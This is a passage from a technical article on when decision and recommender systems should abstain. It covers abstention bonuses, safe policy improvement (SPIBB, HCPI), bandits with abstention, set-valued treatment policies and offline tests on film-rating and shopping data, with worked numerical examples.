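| 70 and over | B | 4 | 4 (100%) | 51–100% |

The ranges are Wilson intervals. For patients under 70, the records favour B. For older patients, B has a perfect record, but B could still be worse than A.

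A model that pools the age groups can hide this. Its data include 504 patients on B, of whom 354 recovered, so it could predict a 70% chance of recovery for an 80-year-old and report a narrow range around it. Almost all of that evidence comes from younger patients. The estimate is unreliable if B works differently in old age, and four records from older patients are too few to show whether it does.

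The ranges also account only for chance. If doctors gave B to the four fittest older patients, the comparison with A is unfair, and 400 patients chosen the same way would produce a narrow range around the wrong number. More records of the same kind fix low support, but they don't remove confounding, the bias that comes from how doctors chose who got B.

*Inverse propensity weighting* shows the effect of low support. It is a common way to estimate how a new *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each case, would have done. The method keeps only the records where the patient received the action that the policy would have picked, and it divides each outcome by the probability of that action. A patient under 70 on drug B counts as two patients. An older patient on B had a propensity of 4 in 1,004, so she counts as 251. If one of those four had not recovered, the estimate for B would fall from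 100% to 75%. If no older patient had received B, the method would have no records of older patients on B to weight.

### Paying a system to abstain

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study policies that can treat, not treat or abstain. They assign each abstention the value

(Y(1) + Y(0))/2 + p

The first part is the average result of choosing between the two actions by coin toss. The second is a small fixed bonus, p, unrelated to the probability p in the last section.

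If the system knew the true effects, the better action would be worth the average of the two outcomes plus half the size of the effect. Abstaining is worth the same average plus p, so it wins when |τ(x)|/2 < p, or

|τ(x)| < 2p

Suppose the bonus p is 0.05 and a patient's chance of recovery is 0.62 with treatment and 0.58 without. Abstaining scores the average of the two chances plus the bonus, 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, which beats the 0.62 for treating. If the chances are 0.75 and 0.55, abstaining scores 0.70 and treating scores 0.75. Abstaining wins in the first case because the effect of treatment, 0.04, is below the cut-off of 2p = 0.10, and loses in the second because the effect is 0.20. In their informal explanation of the proof, Sawarni and colleagues say that abstaining wins when the effect is smaller than p. That is true, but by their definition it also wins when the effect is between p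 and 2p.

A real system doesn't know the effects, and their algorithm never estimates them. It searches a limited class of policies, such as decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value.
3. Keep every other policy in the class whose estimated value is nearly as high. The permitted gap shrinks as the data grow, and it is smaller for policies that rarely differ from the best one.
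4. Turn each of these into an abstaining policy, which recommends an action where it agrees with the best policy and abstains where it disagrees.
5. On the second half, estimate the value of each abstaining policy, including the bonus, and choose the highest.

Suppose every policy in the class treats patients above some age. On the first half of the records, the best cut-off is 62, and cut-offs from 57 to 68 do nearly as well. Comparing 62 with 57 gives a policy that treats patients from age 62, does not treat those below 57, and abstains in between. Comparing 62 with 68 gives one that abstains from 62 to 68. A policy with a wider band receives the bonus more often but makes no recommendation for some patients whose treatment effect may be large. The method uses the second half of the records to choose which band to use, if any.

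Sawarni and colleagues measure success by regret, which here means the value of the best policy in the class that never abstains, minus the value of the policy the algorithm returns. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²)

where n is the number of records and d measures how complex the class of policies is. Apart from the logarithm, this limit falls in proportion to 1/n, so a hundred times more records make it about a hundred times smaller. Without the bonus, when a coin toss replaces each abstention, the limit falls only as 1/√n, and the same extra data make it ten times smaller. Ordinary policy learning has the same 1/√n rate in general.

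The rate is faster partly because the bonus removes the need to resolve near-ties. Telling an effect of +0.01 from one of −0.01, for example, takes a very large number of records. The scoring also contributes, because the abstaining policy receives the bonus and the policy it is compared with cannot. The measured regret can therefore be low, or even negative, when patients do no better. The bonus is also in the denominator of the limit, so halving the bonus doubles the limit.

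The propensity limit κ matters even more because the formula squares it. Lowering κ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the limit on regret 100 times larger. Lowering κ from 0.5 to 4 in 1,004, the value for drug B in older patients, makes the limit on regret more than 15,000 times larger.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

The algorithm above needs the propensities, which researchers know in a randomised trial but not in ordinary medical records. For those, Sawarni and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimate. It combines a model of the propensity with a model g(a, x) that predicts the outcome of action a for a patient with characteristics x. For each patient, the estimated outcome of action a is

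g(a, x) + (y − g(a, x))/e(a, x)

where y is the recorded outcome and e(a, x) is the estimated probability of receiving a. The second term applies only to patients who received a. For everyone else, the estimate is the model's prediction alone.

Suppose the outcome model gives every patient under 70 a 60% chance of recovery on B, when the true figure is 70%. The patients who took B recover 10 points more often than predicted. Half of the group took B, so each of their prediction errors counts double, and the average correction over the whole group is 10 points. This raises the estimate to the true 70%, so the correct propensities make up for the wrong outcome model. A correct outcome model would likewise make up for wrong propensities, because its errors would average zero whatever the weights.

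In practice both models are somewhat wrong, and the extra regret depends on the product of their errors. The method keeps its fast rate if each error shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −1/4. With 10,000 records, each model could be off by about 0.1, since the product, 0.01, is no larger than 1/√n. If both models are badly wrong for the same patients, the method offers no protection. It also divides by the propensity, so it still needs overlap.

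### What the bonus assumes

The bonus represents an assumption that the fallback is slightly better for every patient than choosing between the treatments by coin toss, and this can be badly wrong. Suppose two antibiotics cure 70% and 68% of patients with an infection, and 20% recover with no antibiotic. With a bonus of 0.02, abstaining scores 0.69 + 0.02 = 0.71, so the framework ranks it above either drug. If a physician then picks one of the drugs, that score is about right. If the patient goes home untreated, abstaining is worth only 0.20. The cost rule of the last section avoids this mistake because it uses the value of the actual fallback.

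Sawarni and colleagues give one way to justify a particular bonus. Suppose the outcomes may have shifted since the records were made, by up to α on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. In the worst case, a policy that commits to one action loses α, while one that chooses between the two actions by coin toss loses only α/2. Preparing for the worst shift is equivalent to maximising the value with a bonus of α/2, so a designer who fears a shift of 0.05 could set the bonus p to 0.025. The result holds only if the fallback is a random choice between the two actions.

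The assumption of strict overlap is a bigger limitation, because it rules out cases in which nobody tried an action. The algorithm abstains where good policies disagree, but they can all agree on an action that has no records. For instance, if every policy in the class ignores age, they may all recommend B to an 80-year-old even though no 80-year-old in the data received it. The system needs a separate check that the data include similar people who received the action before it relies on this method.

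A designer can avoid setting a bonus by limiting how often the system abstains. *Treatment Responder Classification with Abstention* applies this approach to a harder problem, finding the individual patients who benefit from a treatment. Average outcomes do not identify them. Suppose 60% of patients recover without a drug and 70% recover with it. The drug may have helped 10% and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40% and harmed 30%. The records would look the same in both cases. The usual solution is to assume *monotonicity*, which here means that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Under that assumption, the share who benefit must be 10%.

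TRECA learns which patients to classify and which to leave for further investigation, subject to a maximum abstention rate. It uses conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that gives the average loss in a set share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. If the system may abstain on 10% of patients, it minimizes risk by abstaining on the 10% with the highest risk, so this measure shows how much abstaining can reduce risk. TRECA uses doubly robust estimates, and an extension covers cases where monotonicity or unconfoundedness may fail.

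### Falling back on an existing policy

Many organisations already have a policy that works reasonably well, such as a treatment guideline or the habits of their staff. *Safe policy improvement* means changing this baseline only when the data give good reason to expect an improvement.

Sawarni and colleagues build a method for this from their abstaining policies. They run the algorithm with several bonuses, from smallest to largest, and let the baseline decide whenever the resulting policy abstains. They then use separate test data to estimate a lower bound on how much each combined policy improves on the baseline, allowing for chance and for the number of policies tested. The method returns the first combined policy whose lower bound is above zero. A larger bonus usually leaves more cases to the baseline, so the later policies are more cautious.

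This removes the imaginary coin toss from the final check, since the test measures the policy with its actual fallback. In simulations with known propensities, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline no more than 5% of the time, as intended. With 500 records or fewer, testing the single best policy against the baseline worked better. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements more often, and they were larger. The data were synthetic and satisfied the method's assumptions, so the results provide little evidence about records with hidden confounding.

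#### Counting past cases

Another approach counts records to decide what to leave to the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies it to sequences of decisions, where each action affects the situation the system faces next. Its method, SPIBB, uses the same kind of count rule as the pediatric ECMO study in the first section. If an action has fewer records in a situation than a set threshold, the new policy chooses it with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough records.

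Suppose the baseline picks action A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. A and B have hundreds of records, and B has done better. C has only four records, all with excellent results. SPIBB leaves C at 10% and moves A's 50% to B, which rises to 90%. Ordinary learning would have chosen C every time. Unlike the abstentions discussed so far, SPIBB can fall back to the baseline for a single action and still choose among the others.

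Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser variant that may choose a rarely seen action less often than the baseline, but never more often. If C's four records had been poor, this variant would have dropped C entirely. It did better than the original in most of their experiments, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The guarantee for the original states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

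(4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) log(2SA·2^S/δ)) − (estimated gain over the baseline)

Here N is the threshold, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, V is the largest possible total reward, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The first term is proportional to 1/√N, so it shrinks as the threshold rises. A higher threshold also leaves more decisions to the baseline, which tends to reduce the gain.

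The formula is far too loose to set a threshold in practice. One of the paper's tests uses a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where γ is 0.95 and the total reward is at most 1. With a threshold of 10 and δ at 5%, the first term is about 181, on a scale where the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records. Designers therefore have to choose the threshold by experiment. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), reports that 10 was the best compromise in its tests.

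The experiments support the method better than the formula does. In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues generated a set of records on the grid, trained each method on it and measured the result. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but did very badly in its worst 1% of runs, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contained them only once or twice, and a lucky result made them look excellent. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in its worst runs, except that it did slightly worse with a low threshold and very small datasets.

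A repeat of the test used records from a policy that picked actions at random, so every action had plenty of support. Ordinary learning became safe once it had 100 recorded runs through the grid. This is good evidence that poor overlap, rather than a general shortage of data, caused the earlier failures.

On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, SPIBB's caution made it do worse than ordinary learning on small datasets, because it kept copying the baseline's bad decisions. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. A designer therefore needs some idea of how good the baseline is before choosing a strict threshold.

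Counting past cases is harder when no two are identical. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues scored each past case with the same action by how similar its state was to the current one, from 1 for identical to 0 for distant, and added up the scores. The total is a usable count only if states that are close by the chosen measure respond alike. Two patients of the same age and weight may look close but react differently to a drug because one has kidney disease.

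#### Accepting or rejecting a whole policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tests a new policy as a whole instead of restricting it case by case. The user sets the lowest acceptable performance and the permitted chance of error, δ. The method uses a fifth of the records to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. If the lower limit on the policy's estimated performance is above the user's minimum, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

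That answer is an abstention by the people or software choosing a policy, and it doesn't identify which cases a deployed recommender should abstain on. A new policy that is much better for most patients but untested in a few rare conditions may fail because of those conditions, and then no patient gets the improvement. SPIBB would keep the baseline's behaviour for the rare conditions and change the rest.

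A policy can also pass a test against the old average while harming a minority of patients. If it raises the recovery rate by 5 points for 900 patients and lowers it by 20 points for another 100, the average still rises by 2.5 points, and with enough records the policy passes. The final test in Sawarni and colleagues' method can pass such a policy too, because it measures only the average improvement.

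Thomas and colleagues estimate a new policy's performance by weighting past sequences of decisions made under an old policy. Each sequence's weight is the probability that the new policy would make the same decisions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If the old policy chose each recorded action half the time and the new one always chooses it, a sequence of ten decisions has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few sequences can dominate the estimate, so this approach needs far more data as sequences get longer.

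The method treats untried actions cautiously. It scales all results to lie between 0 and 1, and an action that never appears in the records adds nothing to the estimate, as if it had the worst possible outcome. The new policy can still pass, but only if its other actions have good enough results in the records.

Repeating the procedure weakens its guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) put the chance of ever accepting an unsafe policy at no more than 2δ over any number of rounds. Thomas's 2017 errata to the paper corrected this limit to kδ for k rounds. With δ at 5%, the limit over ten rounds is 50%, not 10%.

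### When abstaining prevents learning

So far the records have been fixed, but a system in use keeps adding to them, and its abstentions affect what it can learn. Suppose a hospital requires ten records before its system may recommend drug B to older patients, and it has four. If every abstention leads to drug A, the count stays at four, however good B is. If the system instead defers to physicians who see 100 older patients a month and give B to 1% of them, the count grows by about one a month and reaches ten in about half a year.

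The original SPIBB rule keeps collecting records of rare actions because it uses them as often as the baseline did. The looser variant can drop an action after a few bad results and then collect no more data to show whether those results were bad luck. Laroche and colleagues mention that the variant may therefore lose its advantage when a system learns from several rounds of data.

Researchers study the trade-off between learning and earning with *bandit* problems. In each round, the system picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. In *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*, Yang, Jin and Tan (2024) add an option to abstain, which replaces the uncertain reward with a fixed reward or a fixed cost. When the system abstains, it still picks an arm and sees what it would have earned. They compare abstaining to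 buying insurance for a clinical trial, or to paying an advertising platform a fixed price per sale instead of a price per click.

With a fixed abstention cost c and K arms, their algorithm abstains in every round t for which √(K/t) ≥ c. With two arms and a cost of 0.1, it abstains for the first 200 rounds. After that, it abstains only when it tries an arm that is clearly worse than another by at least c. They prove that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than this one's.

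The result depends on seeing the action's outcome even after abstaining. Yang and colleagues point out that otherwise abstaining would amount to skipping the round, and the problem would become trivial. Because someone still takes the action, their abstention is closer to insurance than to withholding a recommendation. A hospital that withholds a drug, by contrast, learns nothing about what the drug would have done.

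Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study that harder situation. In each round, the system receives a case and either abstains, which gives zero reward and no information, or commits to an existing policy. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. Most bandit algorithms try everything at least once and make up for early mistakes later, which doesn't work if one mistake can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

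No algorithm can learn safely here without some assumption that links new cases to familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut assume that the existing policy does well on a familiar case and that its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. Distance from the familiar case is therefore a sign of possible danger, though a distant case may be harmless.

Two negative results have been proved. First, if very unfamiliar cases are common enough that their average distance is infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The second result applies even to cautious algorithms. Suppose there are T rounds and every case lies at distance T. Committing may always gain 1, or it may always lose about L × T. An algorithm that commits even once could lose about L × T, and one that never commits could forgo a total gain of T. No algorithm can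 avoid both risks, so the average regret per round does not shrink to zero.

Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar case, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, and divides it into small cubes. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits in each cube until the results there show that committing does harm, and then abstains in that cube permanently. It is less cautious than a count threshold, which abstains until the evidence shows enough support, because it acts on cases with no records if they are close enough to the familiar one. With T = 10,000 rounds, the radius is about 9.2, so a single mistake inside the region can cause a loss of up to roughly 9.2L.

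If the cases come from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round falls to zero as T grows, but slowly. Ignoring logarithms, the part of the limit on total regret that comes from learning inside the region grows as T to the power (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a case. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 with one feature and about 316,000 with ten. With ten features, the logarithms push the limit past a million, which makes it useless. The limit also includes the benefits lost by always abstaining outside the region. The algorithm also requires the value of L, and a designer who guesses it too low will let the system make larger mistakes than planned.

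### Recommending a set of treatments

A system with weak evidence can sometimes rule out the worst options without choosing among the rest. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that return a set of treatments and leave the final choice to a clinician. A set with one treatment is an ordinary recommendation, and a set with every treatment is a deferral. With two treatments, the policy can only recommend one or defer, so the approach adds most when there are several.

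One of their methods computes a range for the expected outcome of each treatment. It finds the highest lower bound and keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least that high. For patients under 70 in the table of two drugs, the highest lower bound is B's, at 66%. A's upper bound is 64%, so the method recommends B alone. For older patients, the highest lower bound is A's, at 57%, but B's upper bound is 100%, so the method returns both.

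A treatment with almost no records has a very wide range, so it nearly always stays in the set. This is reasonable if the clinician knows that the set lists treatments the data cannot rule out. If she reads it as a list of good options, she will mistake a lack of evidence for an endorsement. Showing the number of records beside each treatment would help her see which ones may be in the set only because they have little data.

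Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use *coverage* in the conformal sense, counting a set as correct if it contains at least one of the best treatments. A system that always returns every treatment has 100% coverage, though it has recommended nothing. They therefore also measure a set by the outcome of the treatment that someone finally picks from it.

The value of a set of treatments depends on who picks from it. Suppose a set contains one treatment with a 70% success rate and another with 50%. Picking at random gives an expected success rate of 60%. If clinicians have historically chosen the better treatment nine times as often as the other, and continue to do so, the expected rate is 68%. The second calculation also requires less overlap, because clinicians need to have used some treatment in the set reasonably often, not each one. This weaker requirement depends on the assumption that clinicians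 will choose from the set in the same proportions as before, but seeing the set may change how they choose.

In a simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for some patients, a tie that policies recommending a single treatment could never show. The method based on ranges returned exactly the two tied treatments for 81% of these patients with a linear model, but for only 31% with a random forest, which produced wider ranges and therefore larger sets of treatments. The method's results thus depend on the quality of its ranges, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues note that there are few reliable ways to compute them.

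They also offer a conformal method. Since nobody knows which treatment was best for a past patient, the method uses the choices of an existing treatment policy instead, and replaces some of them with random treatments to reduce its reliance on them. More randomness generally gives larger sets. Under further assumptions, enough randomness restores the coverage guarantee, but the amount needed depends on the unknown best treatments.

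The conformal method gave most patients several options when applied to 18,538 cycles of hormone treatment for in-vitro fertilisation, with six possible doses. As the randomness decreased, the method dropped the high doses and kept the middle ones. A clinician could then pick the lowest dose in the set to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries, which the outcome measure, the number of follicles, did not include.

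They also applied their methods to 32,480 trauma records, where the choice was whether to give a massive transfusion. The version they selected deferred on 15% of new patients. Estimated patient survival with this version was close to survival under the clinicians' own decisions, so the records show no clear gain from using it.

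## Tests on recorded ratings and purchases

Researchers who study films or shopping have an advantage over those who study treatments. One person may have rated hundreds of films, so a researcher can hide some of those ratings and check whether a recommender predicts them. The usual test of abstention has four steps:

1. Hide part of a record of ratings or purchases.
2. Train the recommender on the rest.
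3. Let it make predictions about the hidden part, but skip those whose support or confidence is below a threshold.
4. Measure the accuracy of the predictions it keeps, and count those it skips.

Some tests score predicted ratings, using only films that the person rated. Others have the system pick a list of, for example, ten films and measure the list's *precision*, which is the share of those films that are among the person's hidden ones. A film the person never rated counts as a miss, even if they would have loved it. Popular films have more ratings, so they are more likely to be among the hidden ones, and a recommender can raise its precision just by recommending popular films to everyone.

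The people in these records never saw the recommendations under test, so the results show only how well a system predicts what people did without them. They don't show whether a recommendation would have changed what someone watched or bought, how much a bad one would have annoyed them, or whether they would have missed the ones the system withheld.

### Leaving out weakly supported films

In an early study of this kind, *Exploiting recommendation confidence in decision-aware recommender systems*, Mesas and Bellogín (2020) added abstention rules to two common types of recommender. The first, a nearest-neighbour system, predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging the ratings of similar users. Their support rule lets the system recommend a film only if at least n of those users rated it. The second, matrix factorization, describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers learned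 from past ratings, and combines the two lists to predict a rating. They used a version that also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, and their uncertainty rule lets the system recommend a film only if that standard deviation is below a limit.

The tests of the rules used two sets of film ratings from MovieLens (100,000 ratings by 943 users, and a million by 6,040) and 1.7 million ratings of 150 jokes from the site Jester. On the smaller film set, the nearest-neighbour system had a precision of 3.7% without a support rule. Requiring five neighbours raised it to 24.5%, and 99.7% of users still received at least one recommendation. But the share of the film catalogue that the system recommended to anyone fell from 62% to 32%. Requiring eight neighbours instead of five lowered all three figures, with precision falling to 22.6%, users served to 67% and the share of the catalogue recommended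 to 22%.

The uncertainty rule for matrix factorization had a steeper trade-off on the same data:

| Highest standard deviation allowed | Precision | Users served | Catalogue recommended | Hits per user, counting all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.3% | 100% | 22.7% | 0.93 |
| 0.98 | 13.3% | 100% | 28.6% | 1.33 |
| 0.90 | 16.5% | 99.5% | 24.8% | 1.64 |
| 0.86 | 21.4% | 80.9% | 19.6% | 1.73 |
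| 0.84 | 28.3% | 59.0% | 15.1% | 1.67 |
| 0.82 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 9.1% | 0.92 |

The last column is precision multiplied by ten and by the share of users served, because the reported precision is averaged only over users who received recommendations. The strictest limit makes precision 3.5 times as high, but 72% of users get nothing, so the average user gets no more good recommendations than before.

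In the middle rows, the number of hits rises because deleting an uncertain film lets a better-supported one move up. Deleting films without replacing them could never raise a user's score, because Mesas and Bellogín divide the hits by ten even when some of the ten slots are blank. Without the support rule, a film with five stars from two similar users outranks a film that averages 4.5 stars from a hundred. This is the same mistake as ranking shop rules by confidence alone, which put saffron and oat milk first.

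A better ranking can provide some of the gain from abstaining without leaving anyone out. Mesas and Bellogín also ranked films by the predicted rating plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. For some multiple, this improved precision on every dataset, sometimes doubling it, without reducing coverage. Subtracting usually worked better for matrix factorization, as one would expect of a cautious rule. Adding worked better for nearest neighbours, perhaps because it favoured films rated by more neighbours.

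On the larger film set, the support rule raised precision from 2.3% to 24.3%. It barely helped on Jester, a set of joke ratings, where precision was 30.8% with the rule and 26–29% without it. Each joke has over 11,000 ratings on average, so few lack support.

Stricter rules also made the lists less novel and less diverse in almost every test. Mesas and Bellogín conclude that confident recommendations tend towards the most popular items, and in the extreme case everyone gets the same list. This may explain part of the gain in precision, since popular films are more likely to be among the hidden ones. The test also counts a hidden film as a hit even if the user gave it one star, though they report that a stricter definition of a hit made almost no difference to which methods did best.

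#### Combining precision and coverage in one score

Choosing a row from the table requires a way to weigh precision against coverage. Mesas and Bellogín first try standard averages of precision P and user coverage Q, such as the harmonic mean, 2PQ/(P + Q). The harmonic mean is highest at a limit of 0.84, where 41% of users receive no recommendations.

They also propose a measure called *user correctness*, which gives partial credit for blank slots. For a list with N slots, h hits and b blanks, it is

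(h + hb/N)/N

In a list with five slots, two hits and three bad films score 0.40, while two hits and three blanks score 0.64. Users who receive nothing score zero. The average score over all users is highest at a limit of 0.86, where 81% of users receive recommendations. A variant gives less credit for blanks if the system missed many good films. Two hits and three blanks then score 1.0 if the user had only two good films to find, but 0.5 if she had twelve. Similar measures for items reward a system for recommending each film to the right users.

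The measure assumes that no recommendation is better than a bad one, but an empty list and a list of five bad films both score zero. It also values a blank at h/N of a hit, so a blank is worth more when the system finds more good films. The cost rule would set that value from the harm of a bad recommendation and the value of the fallback. Mesas and Bellogín leave open how real users compare a missing recommendation with a wrong one, and note that someone who expects ten suggestions may trust the system less if she gets four.

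### Training a system to withhold less

A threshold can also withhold too many predictions. Pérez-López, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Recklessness to Collaborative Filtering based Recommender Systems*, study systems that give a probability for each possible rating, such as 66% for four stars and 34% for five. These systems predict the most likely rating and use its probability as the confidence. The researchers found that the systems tend to spread the probability almost evenly, so even a low threshold removes many predictions. Some of the same researchers had already addressed this trade-off with a different model in *Restricted Bernoulli Matrix Factorization* (González-Prieto, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2022).

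Their method changes the training instead of the threshold. Ordinary training minimises a cost F, which is high when the model gives the recorded ratings a low probability. They minimise

F − α × (sum of the variances of the predicted ratings)

and call α the *recklessness*. In tests on two MovieLens datasets and a smaller one called FilmTrust, positive values generally led to more predictions with lower accuracy, and negative values to fewer predictions with higher accuracy. A designer who could adjust α had a wider choice of accuracy and coverage than one who could not. During tuning this was almost bound to happen, because setting α to zero gives back the original model. The better evidence is that the advantage mostly held on separate test data, though they tried the method on only one type of model.

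Pérez-López and colleagues explain that higher variance makes the probabilities more sharply peaked, but their formula doesn't quite do that. A prediction that is certain of four stars has a variance of 0, an even spread over one to five stars has a variance of 2, and a half-and-half split between one star and five has a variance of 4. The method therefore rewards predictions that the user will either love or hate the film. The half-and-half split has a confidence of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the even spread, so it passes more thresholds even though it is no better a guide to which it will be. This may be why recklessness raises coverage and lowers accuracy. A designer can also use it to raise coverage at a given threshold without improving the predictions.

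### When a stricter threshold makes accuracy worse

Raising the confidence threshold can make the remaining recommendations less accurate, though designers usually expect the opposite. Suppose a system is right on 60% of its low-confidence cases, 90% of its medium ones and 80% of its high ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 77%. Withholding the low cases raises this to 85%, but withholding the medium ones as well lowers it to 80%.

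Doku proves that selective accuracy (one minus the selective error rate) never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence has a higher average accuracy than all the cases above it combined. Raising the threshold removes a band of cases, and the average accuracy of the remaining cases can fall only if the removed cases were more accurate on average.

Doku calls the condition straightforward and presents it mainly as a check to run before using a threshold. The designer sorts held-out cases into bands by confidence and looks for a band that does better than everything ranked above it. In data from the advertising company Criteo, a hand-tuned score failed this check because 9.3% of the visits it ranked lowest led to a purchase or similar outcome, compared with 6.9% of those in the middle. A standard statistical model using the same information ordered the groups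 correctly, with rates of 4.8%, 7.6% and 14.5% from lowest to highest confidence. Passing the check doesn't show that abstaining is worthwhile, because that depends on the fallback.

#### New users, new films and later ratings

Doku tested abstention on the smaller MovieLens set in three ways: by hiding all ratings by some users, by hiding all ratings of some films, and by training on earlier ratings and testing on later ones. The main confidence score was a count of past ratings. For a new user, who has none, it was the number of ratings the film had. For a new film, it was the number the user had given. For later ratings, it was the smaller of those two counts.

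The table shows the root-mean-square error, in stars, after withholding the least confident predictions. This measure gives extra weight to large errors.

| Test and confidence score | None withheld | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users, counts | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.012 |
| New films, counts | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.063 | 1.062 |
| Later ratings, counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.035 |
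| Later ratings, time since last rating and rating speed | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings, disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| Later ratings, random choice | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.024 | 1.028 |

For new users, using counts to choose which quarter of the predictions to withhold cut the error on the rest by about 4%. From the figures, the error on the withheld quarter works out to about 1.18 stars. However, simply predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 1.051 over all the new-user cases, slightly lower than the model's 1.057.

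For later ratings, using counts to decide which predictions to withhold helped at first and then did harm. The predictions withheld between the 10% and 15% levels had an error of only about 0.9 stars, and according to the theorem, withholding a band like this is harmful. At the 25% level, the withheld predictions were more accurate on average than the ones the system kept.

Doku attributes this to drift. Withholding the first 10% helped because it removed users or films with very few ratings, but the number of ratings can't identify users who have rated many films and whose tastes have since changed. The correlation between the count and accuracy was only 0.04. Adding counts to the two time-based measures made them worse, with errors of 1.032 or 1.043 at 25%, depending on the model that combined them.

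The disagreement score came from training the same model five times with different random starting values. All five learned from the same old ratings, so they had no direct information about changed tastes either. Their disagreement seems to have picked out predictions that were difficult for whatever reason, which cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

Updating the threshold on recent data did not solve the problem. Doku split the later ratings into four blocks and reset the threshold for each block using the one before. The average error at 15% abstention was 1.032, compared with 1.028 without updating. Almost all of this difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier block from which to set the threshold. The two methods did equally well in the other three. This fits the earlier finding that recalibrating a score doesn't help if the score ranks the cases in the wrong order.

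Doku also argues against training a classifier to spot predictions with unusually large errors. Such a classifier ranked a large error above an ordinary one 71% of the time on the training data, but only 62% of the time on later ratings. However, a classifier can lose much of its accuracy and still be useful for abstaining. When Doku used a similar model's predictions of large errors to decide which 25% of predictions to withhold, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.016, a better result than using counts.

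Most of these differences are small. Withholding ratings at random gave errors between 1.024 and 1.028, a range of 0.004 that is a rough measure of the noise. The gain for new films (0.006) is barely larger than that, while the gain for new users (0.045) and the harm from counts on later ratings (a rise of 0.014 from the best point) are much larger. The finding about drift still depends on one split of one dataset, as Doku acknowledges. The paper is a March 2026 preprint by a single author at a company, Haske Labs, and Doku has not tested the method on live users.

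#### The shop sessions

Doku also compared two ways of choosing which visitors a shop's system should act on, using 20,000 recorded sessions from RetailRocket, a public dataset of online shopping. The simple method picks the longest sessions. Doku's own model, IntentLens, uses 295 features to estimate what the visitor wants. Each method sorts sessions into high, medium and low confidence, and the system acts only on the high group.

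| | Session length | IntentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions in the high group | 30% | 80% |
| Purchase rate, high group | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Purchase rate, medium group | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Lift (high rate divided by medium rate) | 4.65 | 4.89 |

Doku concludes that IntentLens is more practical because it achieves a similar lift and covers far more sessions. But the two lifts compare different groups. IntentLens put no sessions in its low group, so its medium group contains everything it withheld. The medium group for session length leaves out the weakest sessions, which makes the session-length lift look smaller.

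The purchase counts allow a fairer comparison. Shoppers made 740 purchases, a rate of 3.7%. The high group for session length contains about 614 of them in 6,000 sessions, which leaves 126 in the 14,000 withheld sessions, or 0.9%. The high group for IntentLens contains about 704 in 16,000 sessions, which leaves 36 in the 4,000 withheld sessions, also 0.9%. The lift over all the withheld sessions is about 11 for session length and 4.9 for IntentLens.

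IntentLens covers 10,000 more sessions than the session-length method and gains 90 more purchases, so the extra sessions also have a purchase rate of 0.9%. Whether they are worth covering depends on the cost of acting on a session. To show that IntentLens ranks sessions better, Doku would have to compare the two methods at the same coverage.

Neither purchase rate shows that a recommendation caused a purchase. People who are about to buy may browse for longer, so the session-length rule may mostly select customers who would buy anyway. If a suggestion raised the purchase rate from 10.2% to 10.3% in long sessions and from 0.9% to 1.4% in the others, the shop would gain five times as many additional purchases per suggestion in the sessions where the rule withholds it. Estimating this treatment effect, the change in purchase rate that the suggestion causes, requires comparable sessions with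 and without the suggestion.

### Guaranteed limits on bad items in a list

The thresholds in the methods above come with no guarantee. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) adds a guarantee for systems that rank items, using the Learn then Test method described earlier. The method limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of poor items in a list. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate, α, and the permitted chance of exceeding it, δ.

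Each item gets a score for how likely it is to beat the other candidates. For each threshold it tests, the procedure measures the average share of poor items on n past queries with known answers and adds a safety margin of

√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

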